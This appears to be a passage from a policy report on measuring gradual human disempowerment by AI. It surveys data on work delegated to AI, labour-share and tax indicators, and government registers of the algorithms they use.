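But resistance does not always succeed. Jedlička himself says the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was often short-lived. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a powerful group in its favour, and he warns that a failed uprising can strengthen the people in power. Differences between countries might not help much either. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least influence.

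The outcome could depend on when people act. Strikes and mass protests work best while employers and governments still need people, but that is also when the losses are smallest and hardest to see.

### When the remedy moves power to the state

If elections and markets are not enough, a powerful public body may not solve the problem either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to protect people from another can produce "shifted burdens", in which people become more dependent on the institution that protects them. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes the profits to support everyone. People would still have an income, but they would lose economic influence over the government because it would no longer depend on their earnings. The government would also gain economic influence over them, since they would depend on its payments.

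The same thing can happen in culture. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content has to decide which content is acceptable, and so gains more control over how citizens understand the world, including the government itself. Giving voters more direct power instead would make the state more vulnerable if AI had already distorted what they believe.

An owner with strong powers could create the same problem on a larger scale. If officials could decide which companies may automate and who receives the profits, the politicians who appointed them could use those decisions to reward supporters and punish critics. The history of oil states gives reason to take this risk seriously. Rules that require human approval might not keep people in charge either. Mowshowitz points out that the person approving an AI's decisions may expect to lose her job if she slows things down.

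A responsible institution with weaker powers would avoid much of this danger and could still make elections and markets work better. A union can bargain over one employer's plans, but it can't see how much work AI has taken over across the economy. Voters can't punish a government for a trend that nobody has measured. An institution that measured and published these trends would leave the decisions to workers, voters and customers, though it would have to start while they still had the power to act on the information.

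## What existing data show how much work is delegated to AI?

Statistics offices ask businesses and workers whether they use AI, and AI companies study what customers ask their models to do. These sources show that AI use is common and that businesses hand over whole tasks more often than individuals do. None of them measures the share of work or decisions that people have delegated to AI, because they count businesses, workers, conversations or words.

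### How many businesses and workers use AI

The main American source is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which collects answers from businesses every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17–20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and that 20–23% expected to use it within six months. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, 37% used it.

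These figures depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until October 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A furniture maker that used AI only to screen job applicants could have answered no in October and yes in November.

Reported use almost doubled with the new wording, according to TechInformed. Real growth explains little of that jump. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. At that pace, a rate of 10% would rise to only about 11% in two months.

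Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that a Census economist opposed the new question because the Bureau could no longer compare new figures with those from 2023 to 2025. Ramp's writer supported it because much of the useful work happens in back offices. The new question covers more of the work AI could take over, but anyone following a process that may last decades needs comparable figures. A statistics office can reduce this problem by asking some businesses the old question and others the new one for a while.

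Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, publishes yearly survey figures on how many businesses with at least ten employees use particular AI technologies, such as software that analyses text or recognises images. In 2025, about 20% of these businesses used at least one. The American rate is similar but not directly comparable, because the Census Bureau also counts smaller businesses, which use AI less.

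Surveys of workers give higher figures than surveys of businesses. Allen reports that about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, when about 18% of businesses used any AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of the gap between such estimates to differences in measurement.

The figures differ partly because some count businesses and others count workers. A town might have nine shops with ten employees each and an insurer with 210. If only the insurer uses AI, and only 60 of its staff work with it, then 10% of the town's businesses use AI, 70% of its workers have an employer that uses AI, and 20% of its workers use AI themselves. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of US businesses use AI, or 32% when larger employers count for more.

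In surveys, 41% of workers use AI, but only 32% work for an employer that reports using it. Some managers are probably unaware of AI their staff use, although the gap doesn't prove this because the surveys cover different people and periods. Several large companies told researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that they had felt pressure to provide AI tools because they assumed employees would use them anyway.

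An institution responsible for addressing gradual disempowerment would learn little from any of these rates about how much work businesses delegate to AI. An insurer that uses AI only to edit emails and one that lets AI settle every claim each count as one business using AI.

### How Anthropic classifies a conversation

AI companies can see users' requests directly. For its Economic Index, Anthropic samples conversations with Claude and publishes results every few months. Until early 2026 each report covered about a week of use, but the company now samples continuously.

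Suppose a letting agent asks Claude to answer a tenant's complaint about a broken boiler, then asks for a friendlier tone and ends the conversation. If this conversation enters the sample, Anthropic would process it roughly as follows:

1. Claude reads an anonymised transcript.
2. It matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, a US database of what each occupation does. Here that might be responding to customers' complaints. It also judges whether the purpose is work, study or personal.
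3. It chooses one of five types of interaction. This one is a "feedback loop", because Claude does the task and the agent only asks for a correction.
4. Anthropic counts feedback loops as automation, so the conversation adds to the automated share.

The same complaint could have led to any of the five types.

| Type | What the letting agent does | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Asks for a reply and takes the first version | Automation |
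| Feedback loop | Asks for a reply, then for a friendlier tone | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works out the reply with Claude over several rounds | Augmentation |
| Validation | Writes the reply and asks Claude to check it | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks Claude to explain a landlord's duties | Augmentation |

There is little difference between a feedback loop and task iteration, so a slightly different rule could reclassify many conversations. The transcript also ends before the agent uses the letter. The agent might rewrite it completely or send it unread, and the conversation would count as automation either way.

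A conversation can also count as augmentation when AI replaces somebody else. If the agent used to ask a lawyer about a landlord's duties and now asks Claude, Claude has helped the agent and taken work from the lawyer. This may be common. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analyzed more than 800,000 messages from American users and found that 16.8% of work-related messages concerned tasks associated with another occupation. One example is a salesperson who explores customer data that might once have gone to an analyst.

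### Why chat users and companies look so different

In January 2025, 56% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, counted as augmentation and 41% as automation. Automation had overtaken augmentation by August, but Anthropic's January 2026 report found that the trend had partly reversed by November, with 52% augmentation and 45% automation. The August figures alone could therefore overstate how quickly people were giving up control of their tasks. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as memory and file creation, might have encouraged people to work with Claude more closely. In February 2026 augmentation was at 53%, according to PPC Land.

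Many companies connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API), so requests can reach the model without anyone typing into a chat window. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through the API was automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai.

Anthropic reported in March that this share had fallen sharply by February 2026. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had grown to make up a large part of the API traffic, and it splits a job into many small requests that Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks. A whole project handed over by one programmer could appear in the data as hundreds of tasks, so the fall doesn't mean companies had taken work back.

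The product someone uses can affect how much they delegate to AI more than the task does. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session had one human prompt.

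OpenAI's *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide in the use of Codex, a tool that carries out tasks by running commands and changing files. In June 2026, Codex produced 16.5% of all the text that Codex and ChatGPT generated for people with individual accounts, 63.3% for organisations' accounts and 99.8% for OpenAI's own staff.

Here too, the result depends on the unit measured. Codex produced most of organisational users' text, but only 17.3% of those users had used it in the previous four weeks. More text also doesn't necessarily mean more delegated decisions. An AI can write thousands of lines of code to a detailed specification, but it can also decide to refuse someone a loan and output only one word. The estimated time a person would need for a task is a better guide. The share of individual Codex users who requested tasks estimated to take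 an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026.

### What one company's records leave out

If a law firm switches from Claude to ChatGPT, delegation appears to fall in Anthropic's data and rise in OpenAI's, although nothing has changed for the firm's clients. A move between two products of the same company can also look like a change in behaviour, as happened when programming work shifted from Claude.ai to the API.

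The most detailed public data are in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which gives figures by country and shows that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task at work as outside it. But the figures exclude accounts that organisations manage, where delegation is probably greatest, and include a lot of private use. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reported in 2025 that more than 70% of queries had nothing to do with work.

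Anthropic linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. They were predicting what AI will be able to do, which may differ from what employers will let it do. The sample is also far from typical. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

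Developers' logs can also omit the automation around a model. An MIT study describes a technology company that used AI to sort customers' questions, then used older software to send a fixed reply for each category. The AI developer would see only the sorting, although the two programs together automated the whole exchange.

### From doing the work to supervising it

That study is the one that EconoTimes reported in October 2026 as having found employees moving into supervisory roles. The original is older: Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, published their findings in April. Between 2023 and 2025 their group held dozens of interviews at more than 20 companies, most of them large and long established, in four areas:

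- healthcare and life sciences
- retail
- finance, insurance and real estate
- manufacturing

They also met representatives of more than 50 organisations and drew on a large survey of workers from late 2023. Google and the Siegel Family Endowment paid for the work. Companies could comment on the findings but could not change them.

Armstrong and Shah found that AI was shifting people from doing tasks to checking them. At the hospital network Mass General Brigham, for instance, AI drafted replies to patients' messages for doctors and nurses to edit. The researchers did not see significant layoffs.

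These interviews are useful evidence of how delegation begins, but they don't show how far it has gone. The researchers often interviewed managers rather than the people whose work had changed, and they don't report how many employees became supervisors. Some of the jobs they describe were predictions of what companies would need if their AI projects succeeded. Most of the interviews also took place before companies began using AI agents widely.

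More recent evidence comes from AI companies, which have an interest in the results. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews covering 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, so counting layoffs would miss much of the change.

AI companies delegate even more of their work to AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. At OpenAI, the heaviest users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day (OpenAI, *How agents are transforming work*), which is more than anyone can closely supervise.

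EconoTimes also describes an August 2026 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that repeated requests to approve an agent's actions may make users pay less attention. A person who approves 300 decisions a day could be called a "supervisor" whether they are exercising judgement or just clicking a button.

### Who could supply the missing figures

None of these surveys and usage studies records who made the final decision in a particular case, or whether anyone could have overruled it. They measure agents' activity in words, hours and requests rather than money, so they can't show how much agents spend without a person approving each purchase.

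Employers hold much of the missing information. One insurer in the MIT study received more than 300 proposals for using AI in 2023 and chose about 30, and a committee reviewed ideas for their financial effect and compliance with the rules. A company with such a committee can at least list where it uses AI. The logs that the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems could also help if someone combined them.

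A statistics office could ask employers about one common type of decision at a time, such as whether to grant a refund. It could ask how many refund requests a company decided last month, how many AI settled without a person opening the case, and how many AI decisions a person changed. It could also ask who has the authority to reverse a decision and how long that takes. This would extend the AI questions that the Census Bureau has already added to its business survey, which cover business functions and workers' tasks. Small businesses might struggle to answer, so a first survey could be limited to large ones.

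Developers could report the number and type of tasks delegated to their AI systems if a law required them all to use the same categories. Anthropic voluntarily took part in a 2026 pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies of how people use Claude. The pilot showed that outsiders can study such data without reading private conversations.

Banks and payment companies are the natural sources of data on spending, provided they can tell an agent's purchases from its owner's. A financial regulator could require them to label purchases made by agents and report the totals, along with the spending limits that customers set.

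Statistics offices would be the best place to combine these figures. Many can already legally require businesses to answer their questions and must keep individual answers confidential, which would make it easier for companies to reveal how little their staff still decide.

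## Which economic indicators would show human influence falling?

If institutions came to need people less, that would eventually change who earns money, who spends it and who pays tax. National accounts already record some of these flows every quarter. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking the labour share and the distribution of wealth, along with three newer measures of AI's part in the economy. They also expect people to lose power as consumers and as taxpayers, which implies two more measures.

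| Indicator | Definition | Can anyone compute it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | The part of national income paid for human work | Yes, from national accounts |
| Spread of capital ownership | How much wealth, and income from it, goes to ordinary households | Yes, from surveys and financial accounts |
| Household consumption | Household spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces | Yes, from national accounts |
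| Taxes on work | Taxes on pay as a share of all tax revenue | Roughly, from tax records |
| AI's share of GDP | The part of GDP due to AI, separate from labour and other capital | Only with strong assumptions |
| Corporate decisions by AI | The fraction of large companies' major decisions that AI mainly makes | It would take companies' internal records |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Money that AI systems spend without a person approving each purchase | It would take payment data that identify AI buyers |

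### A record low, depending on the measure

American workers received 52.8% of what businesses produced in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

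The Bureau's series covers businesses outside farming, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Kulveit and colleagues' claim, based on data for the whole economy, that the share has stayed near 60% for more than a century. A third measure, which leaves out everything self-employed people earn from their own work, is lower than both. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employee compensation made up 49.6% of all income earned in the US in the third quarter of 2026. That year could be the first since records began in 1929 in which it falls below half.

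Economists disagree about how much of the long decline in labour's share of income reflects weaker bargaining power, automation or changes in how businesses record their income (International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026)). To see the effect of recording, suppose a dental practice pays its staff $300,000 and the dentist who owns it $200,000. If she starts taking $120,000 of her pay as profit because the tax is lower, the practice's labour share falls from 100% to 76%, even though she treats the same patients.

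Another dispute is whether to subtract the cost of replacing worn-out equipment before calculating the labour share. Suppose workers earn 60 of every 100 dollars of output, and companies need 15 to replace old machines. Workers then get 60 of the 85 dollars left to spend, or 71%. If pay falls to 57 dollars and replacement costs rise to 20, the ordinary labour share drops by three percentage points, but workers' share of spendable income stays at 71%. Computers and software need replacing quickly, so the choice of measure matters more as companies invest in AI.

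The causes may also have changed. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) attributes the decline first to globalisation and automation, and later to "superstar" firms, which earn large revenues with relatively few workers.

### How automation lowers the share, and what can raise it

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises the two opposing effects of automation in their framework. Machines displace people from some tasks, which reduces demand for labour. But automation also raises output and can lead to new tasks that people do better, which increases that demand.

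In a simple version, customers spend the same amount on each of 100 tasks. People do 60 of them, so the labour share is 60%. If machines take over ten of those 60, the share falls to 50%. Workers' total pay still rises if automation increases output by more than 20%, because half of the larger economy is then worth more than 60% of the smaller one.

The labour share can recover if new work appears. If ten new tasks for people replace ten old ones that machines did, people are back to 60 tasks out of 100. The share can also rise without new tasks when machines become cheaper but can't substitute for people. Suppose a hospital spends equal amounts on scans and nursing, and each patient needs a fixed amount of both. If the price of scans halves, nursing goes from 50% of the bill to 67%. The result depends on how easily buyers can switch between inputs, which economists call the elasticity of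 substitution. Stronger unions could also raise the share if employers didn't respond by automating more.

How far the labour share falls can depend heavily on how much new work appears for people. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the share falls as AI spreads and then settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear for people, or about 60% if new tasks fully offset automation. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they show why Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could do most new tasks as soon as they appear. New tasks would then do much less to restore the labour share than they did after earlier waves of automation.

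Earlier automation hurt some workers. In a study of US local labour markets (described in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more industrial robot per thousand workers cut the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

### AI has probably had little effect so far

Most of the fall in the US labour share since 2000 happened long before modern AI. Phillips's chart shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. The economist Gregory Daco says in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) that the recent productivity gains also predate AI.

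*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that AI may have reduced the labour share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points. Routine revisions to the data can be larger than that. Indeed Hiring Lab reported a first estimate of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported a revised figure of 53.7%. An institution watching this indicator could therefore miss AI's effect for years, or mistake a revision for it.

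Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers, although it might already be replacing some younger and less experienced ones (Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026)). Employers' announcements suggest a larger effect. Employers blamed AI for 121,401 of the 617,189 job cuts they announced in the first ten months of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (方 (2026)). But they blamed AI for only 1,265 cuts in October, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales.

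A falling labour share also doesn't mean that workers are getting poorer. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that wages in a competitive economy are highest at a particular labour share, which depends on the amount of capital per worker. Above that level, more automation raises wages while reducing workers' share of output. They estimate that the labour share is above that level in the US and 11 other industrialised countries, and that the decline in the US labour share accounted for 16% of the country's real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

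*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reports a similar result for AI in particular. In its model, expanding AI by 10% raises wages but lowers the labour share by about 1% of its value. If these papers are right, rising wages are weak evidence that people are keeping their influence.

### How growth can hide the loss

Wages are only part of what people receive, since many households also own shares, pensions or property. A simple indicator can combine the two:

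H = labour share + b × capital share

H is the share of all income that reaches ordinary households, and b is the share of capital income that reaches them. The figures below are invented, and they treat all income that doesn't go to labour as capital income.

| | Before | After automation | After automation, with output tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
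| H | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Total output | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Income of ordinary households | 72 | 51 | 153 |
| All other income | 28 | 49 | 147 |

If output stays the same, ordinary households lose almost a third of their income. Output would have to grow by about 41% to keep their income at 72. If output triples, their income more than doubles, but all other income grows more than fivefold, so they are disempowered in relative terms even though they are richer.

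Wider ownership could prevent the fall in H. With a labour share of 0.30, b would have to double to 0.60 to keep H at 0.72. If the labour share fell to zero, H would equal b, and all of ordinary people's income would come from what they owned.

The richest 10% of American households hold nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the richest 1% hold about a third, while the bottom half holds 2%, according to figures from Barr that 方 reported. If "ordinary" means the bottom 90%, and capital income is distributed like wealth, b would be a little over 0.25. It could be lower for AI profits, since much of these households' wealth is in their homes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest comparing the distribution of wealth in AI-heavy industries with that in industries that rely on people, which would help to settle this.

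Income is also concentrated, though less so than wealth. The highest-earning fifth of US households received 52% of all income in 2024 and the lowest-earning fifth only 3%, Barr said in a July speech (Federal Reserve, 2026). The formula for H does not capture some of this concentration because it counts all pay, including that of chief executives and highly paid AI researchers, as reaching ordinary households. A statistics office could correct this by calculating H separately for each income group.

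### Taxes from work may fall before consumption does

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes labour income as the main source of revenue in advanced economies, supplemented by consumption taxes. In the EU, taxes on labour bring in about half of all tax revenue.

The US figure is harder to calculate because the individual income tax covers dividends and other investment income as well as pay. That tax raised about half of federal revenue in 2024, and payroll taxes raised about a third. Taxes on work therefore raised between about a third and five-sixths of the total, probably closer to five-sixths because most taxable income is pay. Tax authorities could narrow this range using the returns they already have.

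Total revenue can rise even as this share falls. Suppose the government in the example taxes labour income at 25% and capital income at 15%. It first collects 21, of which 71% comes from work. After automation, with output tripled, it collects 54, but only 42% comes from work. A finance minister would have little reason to worry, even though the government now relies much less on its citizens' jobs.

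ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, expects most displaced workers to find new occupations and thinks governments should not change the tax base in anticipation of a wage collapse. It has modelled how far the labour share would have to fall before tax revenue fell. This helps with budget planning, but the effect on people's influence depends on the source of the revenue as well as the amount.

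This indicator can give a false alarm too. Korinek and Lockwood explain that a constant tax on consumption is equivalent to a tax on labour income plus a tax on existing wealth. If a government cut income tax and raised sales tax, the recorded share of tax revenue from work would fall, but workers would still pay much of the tax through their purchases. Analysts would therefore have to estimate how much consumption tax people pay out of their wages.

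Korinek and Lockwood describe two stages in a possible transition to an economy run mostly by AI. In the first, AI replaces human labour but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so governments can rely on consumption taxes. In the second, autonomous AI systems use a growing share of the economy's resources for purposes other than human consumption, and governments would have to tax those systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4%.

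If this sequence is right, household consumption is a late indicator, because it would fall clearly only in the second stage. Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at around 70% of GDP and describe it as fairly stable. The labour share reached its record low in the second quarter of 2026. Consumer spending still accelerated that quarter, and corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026)).

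A shift of income from workers to owners could still reduce consumption earlier, because wealthy owners tend to spend less of each extra dollar. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* treats this as one way rapid AI adoption could cause a slump. But borrowing, government benefits or heavy spending by the rich could hide the shift for some time.

The consumption share can also fall for harmless reasons. If households spend 70 out of a GDP of 100, and companies then spend an additional 5 on building data centres, the share drops to about 67% even though no household has lost anything. A permanent fall would be more worrying, especially if the data centres mainly served other AI systems.

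### Why AI's share of GDP is hard to isolate

National accounts divide income mainly into pay and profits. AI has no category of its own because the money AI systems make goes to their owners. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share separately from labour's and capital's, but it isn't obvious what they should count.

Suppose an insurer adds 100 to GDP, with 60 going to its staff and 40 to its owners. It then replaces most of the staff with an AI service that costs 15, so pay falls to 20 and profit rises to 65. AI's share could be the 15 that the developer receives, the 40 in wages that AI replaced, or the 15 plus the 25 in extra profit. The last two are equal here, but they would differ if the insurer also cut its prices or handled more claims. The accounts show only the 15, as the developer's income, some of which goes to its own staff and to suppliers of chips and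 electricity. They don't distinguish the insurer's extra profit from any other profit.

Economists can give AI its own share of income in a model. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, AI earns 20.6% of income, workers earn 53% and other capital earns the rest. The 20.6% is an assumption of the model, not a measurement.

The 2025 System of National Accounts, the latest version of the international standard for calculating GDP, makes AI somewhat more visible. The previous version did not define AI, and according to a guidance note from the UN Statistics Division, AI is often embedded in other technologies. Under the new standard, statistics offices show AI as a separate item within computer software and record data and databases in their own category, according to the IMF's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*. They value purchased AI software at its market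 price, and AI software that a company builds for itself at its production cost.

These changes will help measure investment in AI, but not AI's share of GDP. An AI system that cost $1 billion to build and replaces $10 billion in wages every year would enter the accounts as a $1 billion asset. If the insurer pays for AI by monthly subscription, it doesn't own an asset. Data centres and chips belong to other categories, such as buildings and equipment.

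Statistics offices may struggle to produce figures even for the new item. During consultations on the standard, some UN Statistics Division experts doubted they could find the data for separate categories for software, AI and databases. Countries plan to adopt the standard around 2029 or 2030, so comparable figures are several years away.

Until then, researchers can estimate investment indirectly. The OECD's *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts with existing totals for items such as software and staff training. It multiplies each total by an "AI intensity", the share that probably concerns AI, estimated from patents, academic programmes and workforce statistics. For example, if companies spent $100 billion on software and the intensity was 8%, the estimate would be $8 billion. Using this kind of method, the OECD estimated US investment in AI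 research and development at about €90 billion. This measures spending on AI development, but not how much of the economy's income organisations earn by using AI in place of people.

### Decisions and purchases made by AI

The fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI would measure control more directly than any of these shares of income. Kulveit and colleagues mention hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers as decisions that companies might increasingly give to AI, but they don't explain how to calculate the fraction or estimate its current value.

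The result would depend heavily on how an analyst weighted the decisions. Suppose a manufacturer places 990 orders for parts at $10,000 each and makes ten investments of $10 million each. If AI places all the orders and people choose all the investments, AI makes 99% of the decisions but controls 9% of the spending. Publishing both figures would avoid some confusion. The analyst would also need a rule for classifying cases where AI recommends one factory site out of fifty and the board approves it after a short discussion. Board papers could show how many options the directors saw and how often they rejected the AI's first choice.

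Unsupervised AI spending is easier to define, because every purchase has a price and a time. The total would need to exclude older automation, such as the software that already buys online advertisements and shares without a person approving each transaction. Otherwise it would be huge even if nobody had delegated anything to a modern AI agent. The definition could be limited to purchases where the AI chose what to buy, from whom and for how much.

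The totals would mean little without the agents' spending limits. An agent that spends $1,000 a month on office supplies within a fixed budget is much less concerning than one that can raise its own budget. It would also help to know how often owners cancel an agent's purchases or reduce its limit.

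## Can governments track the decisions they themselves hand to AI?

A government should find it easier to measure its own delegation to AI than a statistics office would to measure delegation by businesses, because the government employs the staff, signs the contracts and keeps the case files. Several governments already publish registers of the algorithms or AI systems they use, and these are the closest indicator of delegation by the state. But the number of systems doesn't show how many decisions have been delegated, because one system might settle a hundred cases a year and another a million.

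### What public bodies have to register

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template for public descriptions of algorithmic tools. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central departments, and agencies that deal with the public, to publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions about people or interacts directly with the public. The Dutch Algorithm Register takes entries from every level of government, including municipalities and water authorities.

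In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, collects an inventory from each agency of its AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) covers planned, piloted, active and recently retired uses.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish an impact assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. Canada's AI Register, launched in November 2025, also lists systems that make no decisions about people. The EU's database of high-risk systems depends on the postponed parts of the AI Act.

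| Register | What it should contain | Main exemptions | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK standard | Tools that influence decisions about people or deal with the public | Police, sensitive information, models used for policy-making | 125 (April 2026) |
| Dutch register | High-risk AI and "impactful" algorithms; others are welcome | Some criminal investigation tools | 1,450 (June 2026) |
| US inventory | Nearly all uses of AI, with common office tools in a separate list | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, national security systems, most basic research | 3,611 (2025 inventory) |
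| Canada's Directive and AI Register | Impact assessments for automated decisions; a list of AI systems | The Directive omits the tax agency, the armed forces and national security systems | 409 in the register (November 2025) |
| EU database | High-risk systems and public bodies' use of them | The public cannot see entries on policing and migration | None compulsory yet |

These totals do not show which government delegates most. The British figure, from *Designing transparency for government AI*, leaves out internal chatbots and civil servants' own use of tools such as Microsoft Copilot. The Dutch figure includes some simple programs, such as a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate decide which new care providers to look at first. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) lists only 41 of the Dutch entries as high-risk AI systems and 653 as "impactful" algorithms. About half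 of the American uses were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

Growth over time is also hard to measure. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the annual increase in the US at 105%, starting from 1,757 uses in 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* implies a starting figure of more than 2,100. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but the agency told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much, because it had started to report research projects that it previously left out.

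### What the registers miss

Auditors have found large gaps in the American inventories. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The IRS could withhold 65 of them from the public because they were sensitive or were exempt research. Its internal list also omitted several AI tools that help build criminal cases. One project that looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS systems began in November 2022, but the IRS did not add it to the inventory until June 2025.

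The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, although it had at least one system it should have reported. Officials told GAO they had thought they had nothing to report, and also cited poor documentation and staff turnover (Hansen, in *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*). After an earlier review of 23 agencies, GAO told 15 of them to correct or complete their inventories. Carelessness and confusion seem to explain these gaps at least as much as secrecy does.

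The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in October 2024 that only 5% of the 433 AI systems it had identified in central government were in the public register. Members of parliament complained about the pace, and ministries promised to enter their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. The register has grown by about 40% since July 2025. But according to a finance ministry letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the tax authority had 84 impactful algorithms and had published 35 entries, and the agency that pays benefits did not plan to finish until 2026.

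The British government reports in *Working in the open* that by the end of 2025 its departments had published records of all the relevant tools they had identified by that March. That claim does not cover the agencies attached to those departments. Police forces don't have to take part, and DSIT, the department that runs the standard for these records, listed only two from police in its *Response* to an information request. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, the campaign group spent a year filing information requests before it learned much about a Home Office tool that recommends migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement.

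Some delegation never becomes a project that anyone could register. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) used security records to identify the AI websites that provincial civil servants visited between April and August 2025. The one approved chatbot accounted for 6% of their use of generative AI websites, and popular alternatives accounted for the rest. An official who asks one of these alternatives whether an applicant's explanation is believable may be delegating part of a decision, but a list of approved systems would not show that.

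AI can also arrive through suppliers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that companies had sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had not specifically asked for it. A caseworker might start relying on a new summary button in familiar software before anyone in the department has considered whether AI should summarise cases.

### What one entry reveals

Employment and Social Development Canada, which runs the country's unemployment insurance, has a system called Employment Insurance ML Workload in the AI Register. When a claimant's circumstances change, the department may need to recalculate the benefit. The system works on "identifying cases where a recalculation will not result in any change", according to the register entry quoted in *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026).

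This shows what the prediction is for and which department uses it. The register also has fields for a system's main users, status, data sources, developer and expected results. Das and colleagues list no fields for how many cases a system handles, who closes them or how often an officer disagrees with it.

Suppose the department has 100,000 recalculations waiting and the system marks 60,000 as unlikely to change anything. Officers might check all 60,000, starting with the easiest, or check a sample of 1,000 and close the rest, or the department might close all 60,000 without anyone opening a file. The same entry could describe both the first arrangement, which hands over no decisions, and the last, which hands over 60,000. If the system wrongly marked 1% of these cases, 600 people could go on receiving the wrong amount.

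Canada's Directive should provide more information about a system like this one. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the rule applies even when an officer makes the final decision and the system only supplies a score or a summary. This definition is good for tracking delegation because it does not depend on a department's opinion of how much the AI matters. But the department completes the impact assessment before it starts using the system. The assessment can describe the planned role of officers, but finding out what they do once they have a backlog to clear would still require a count.

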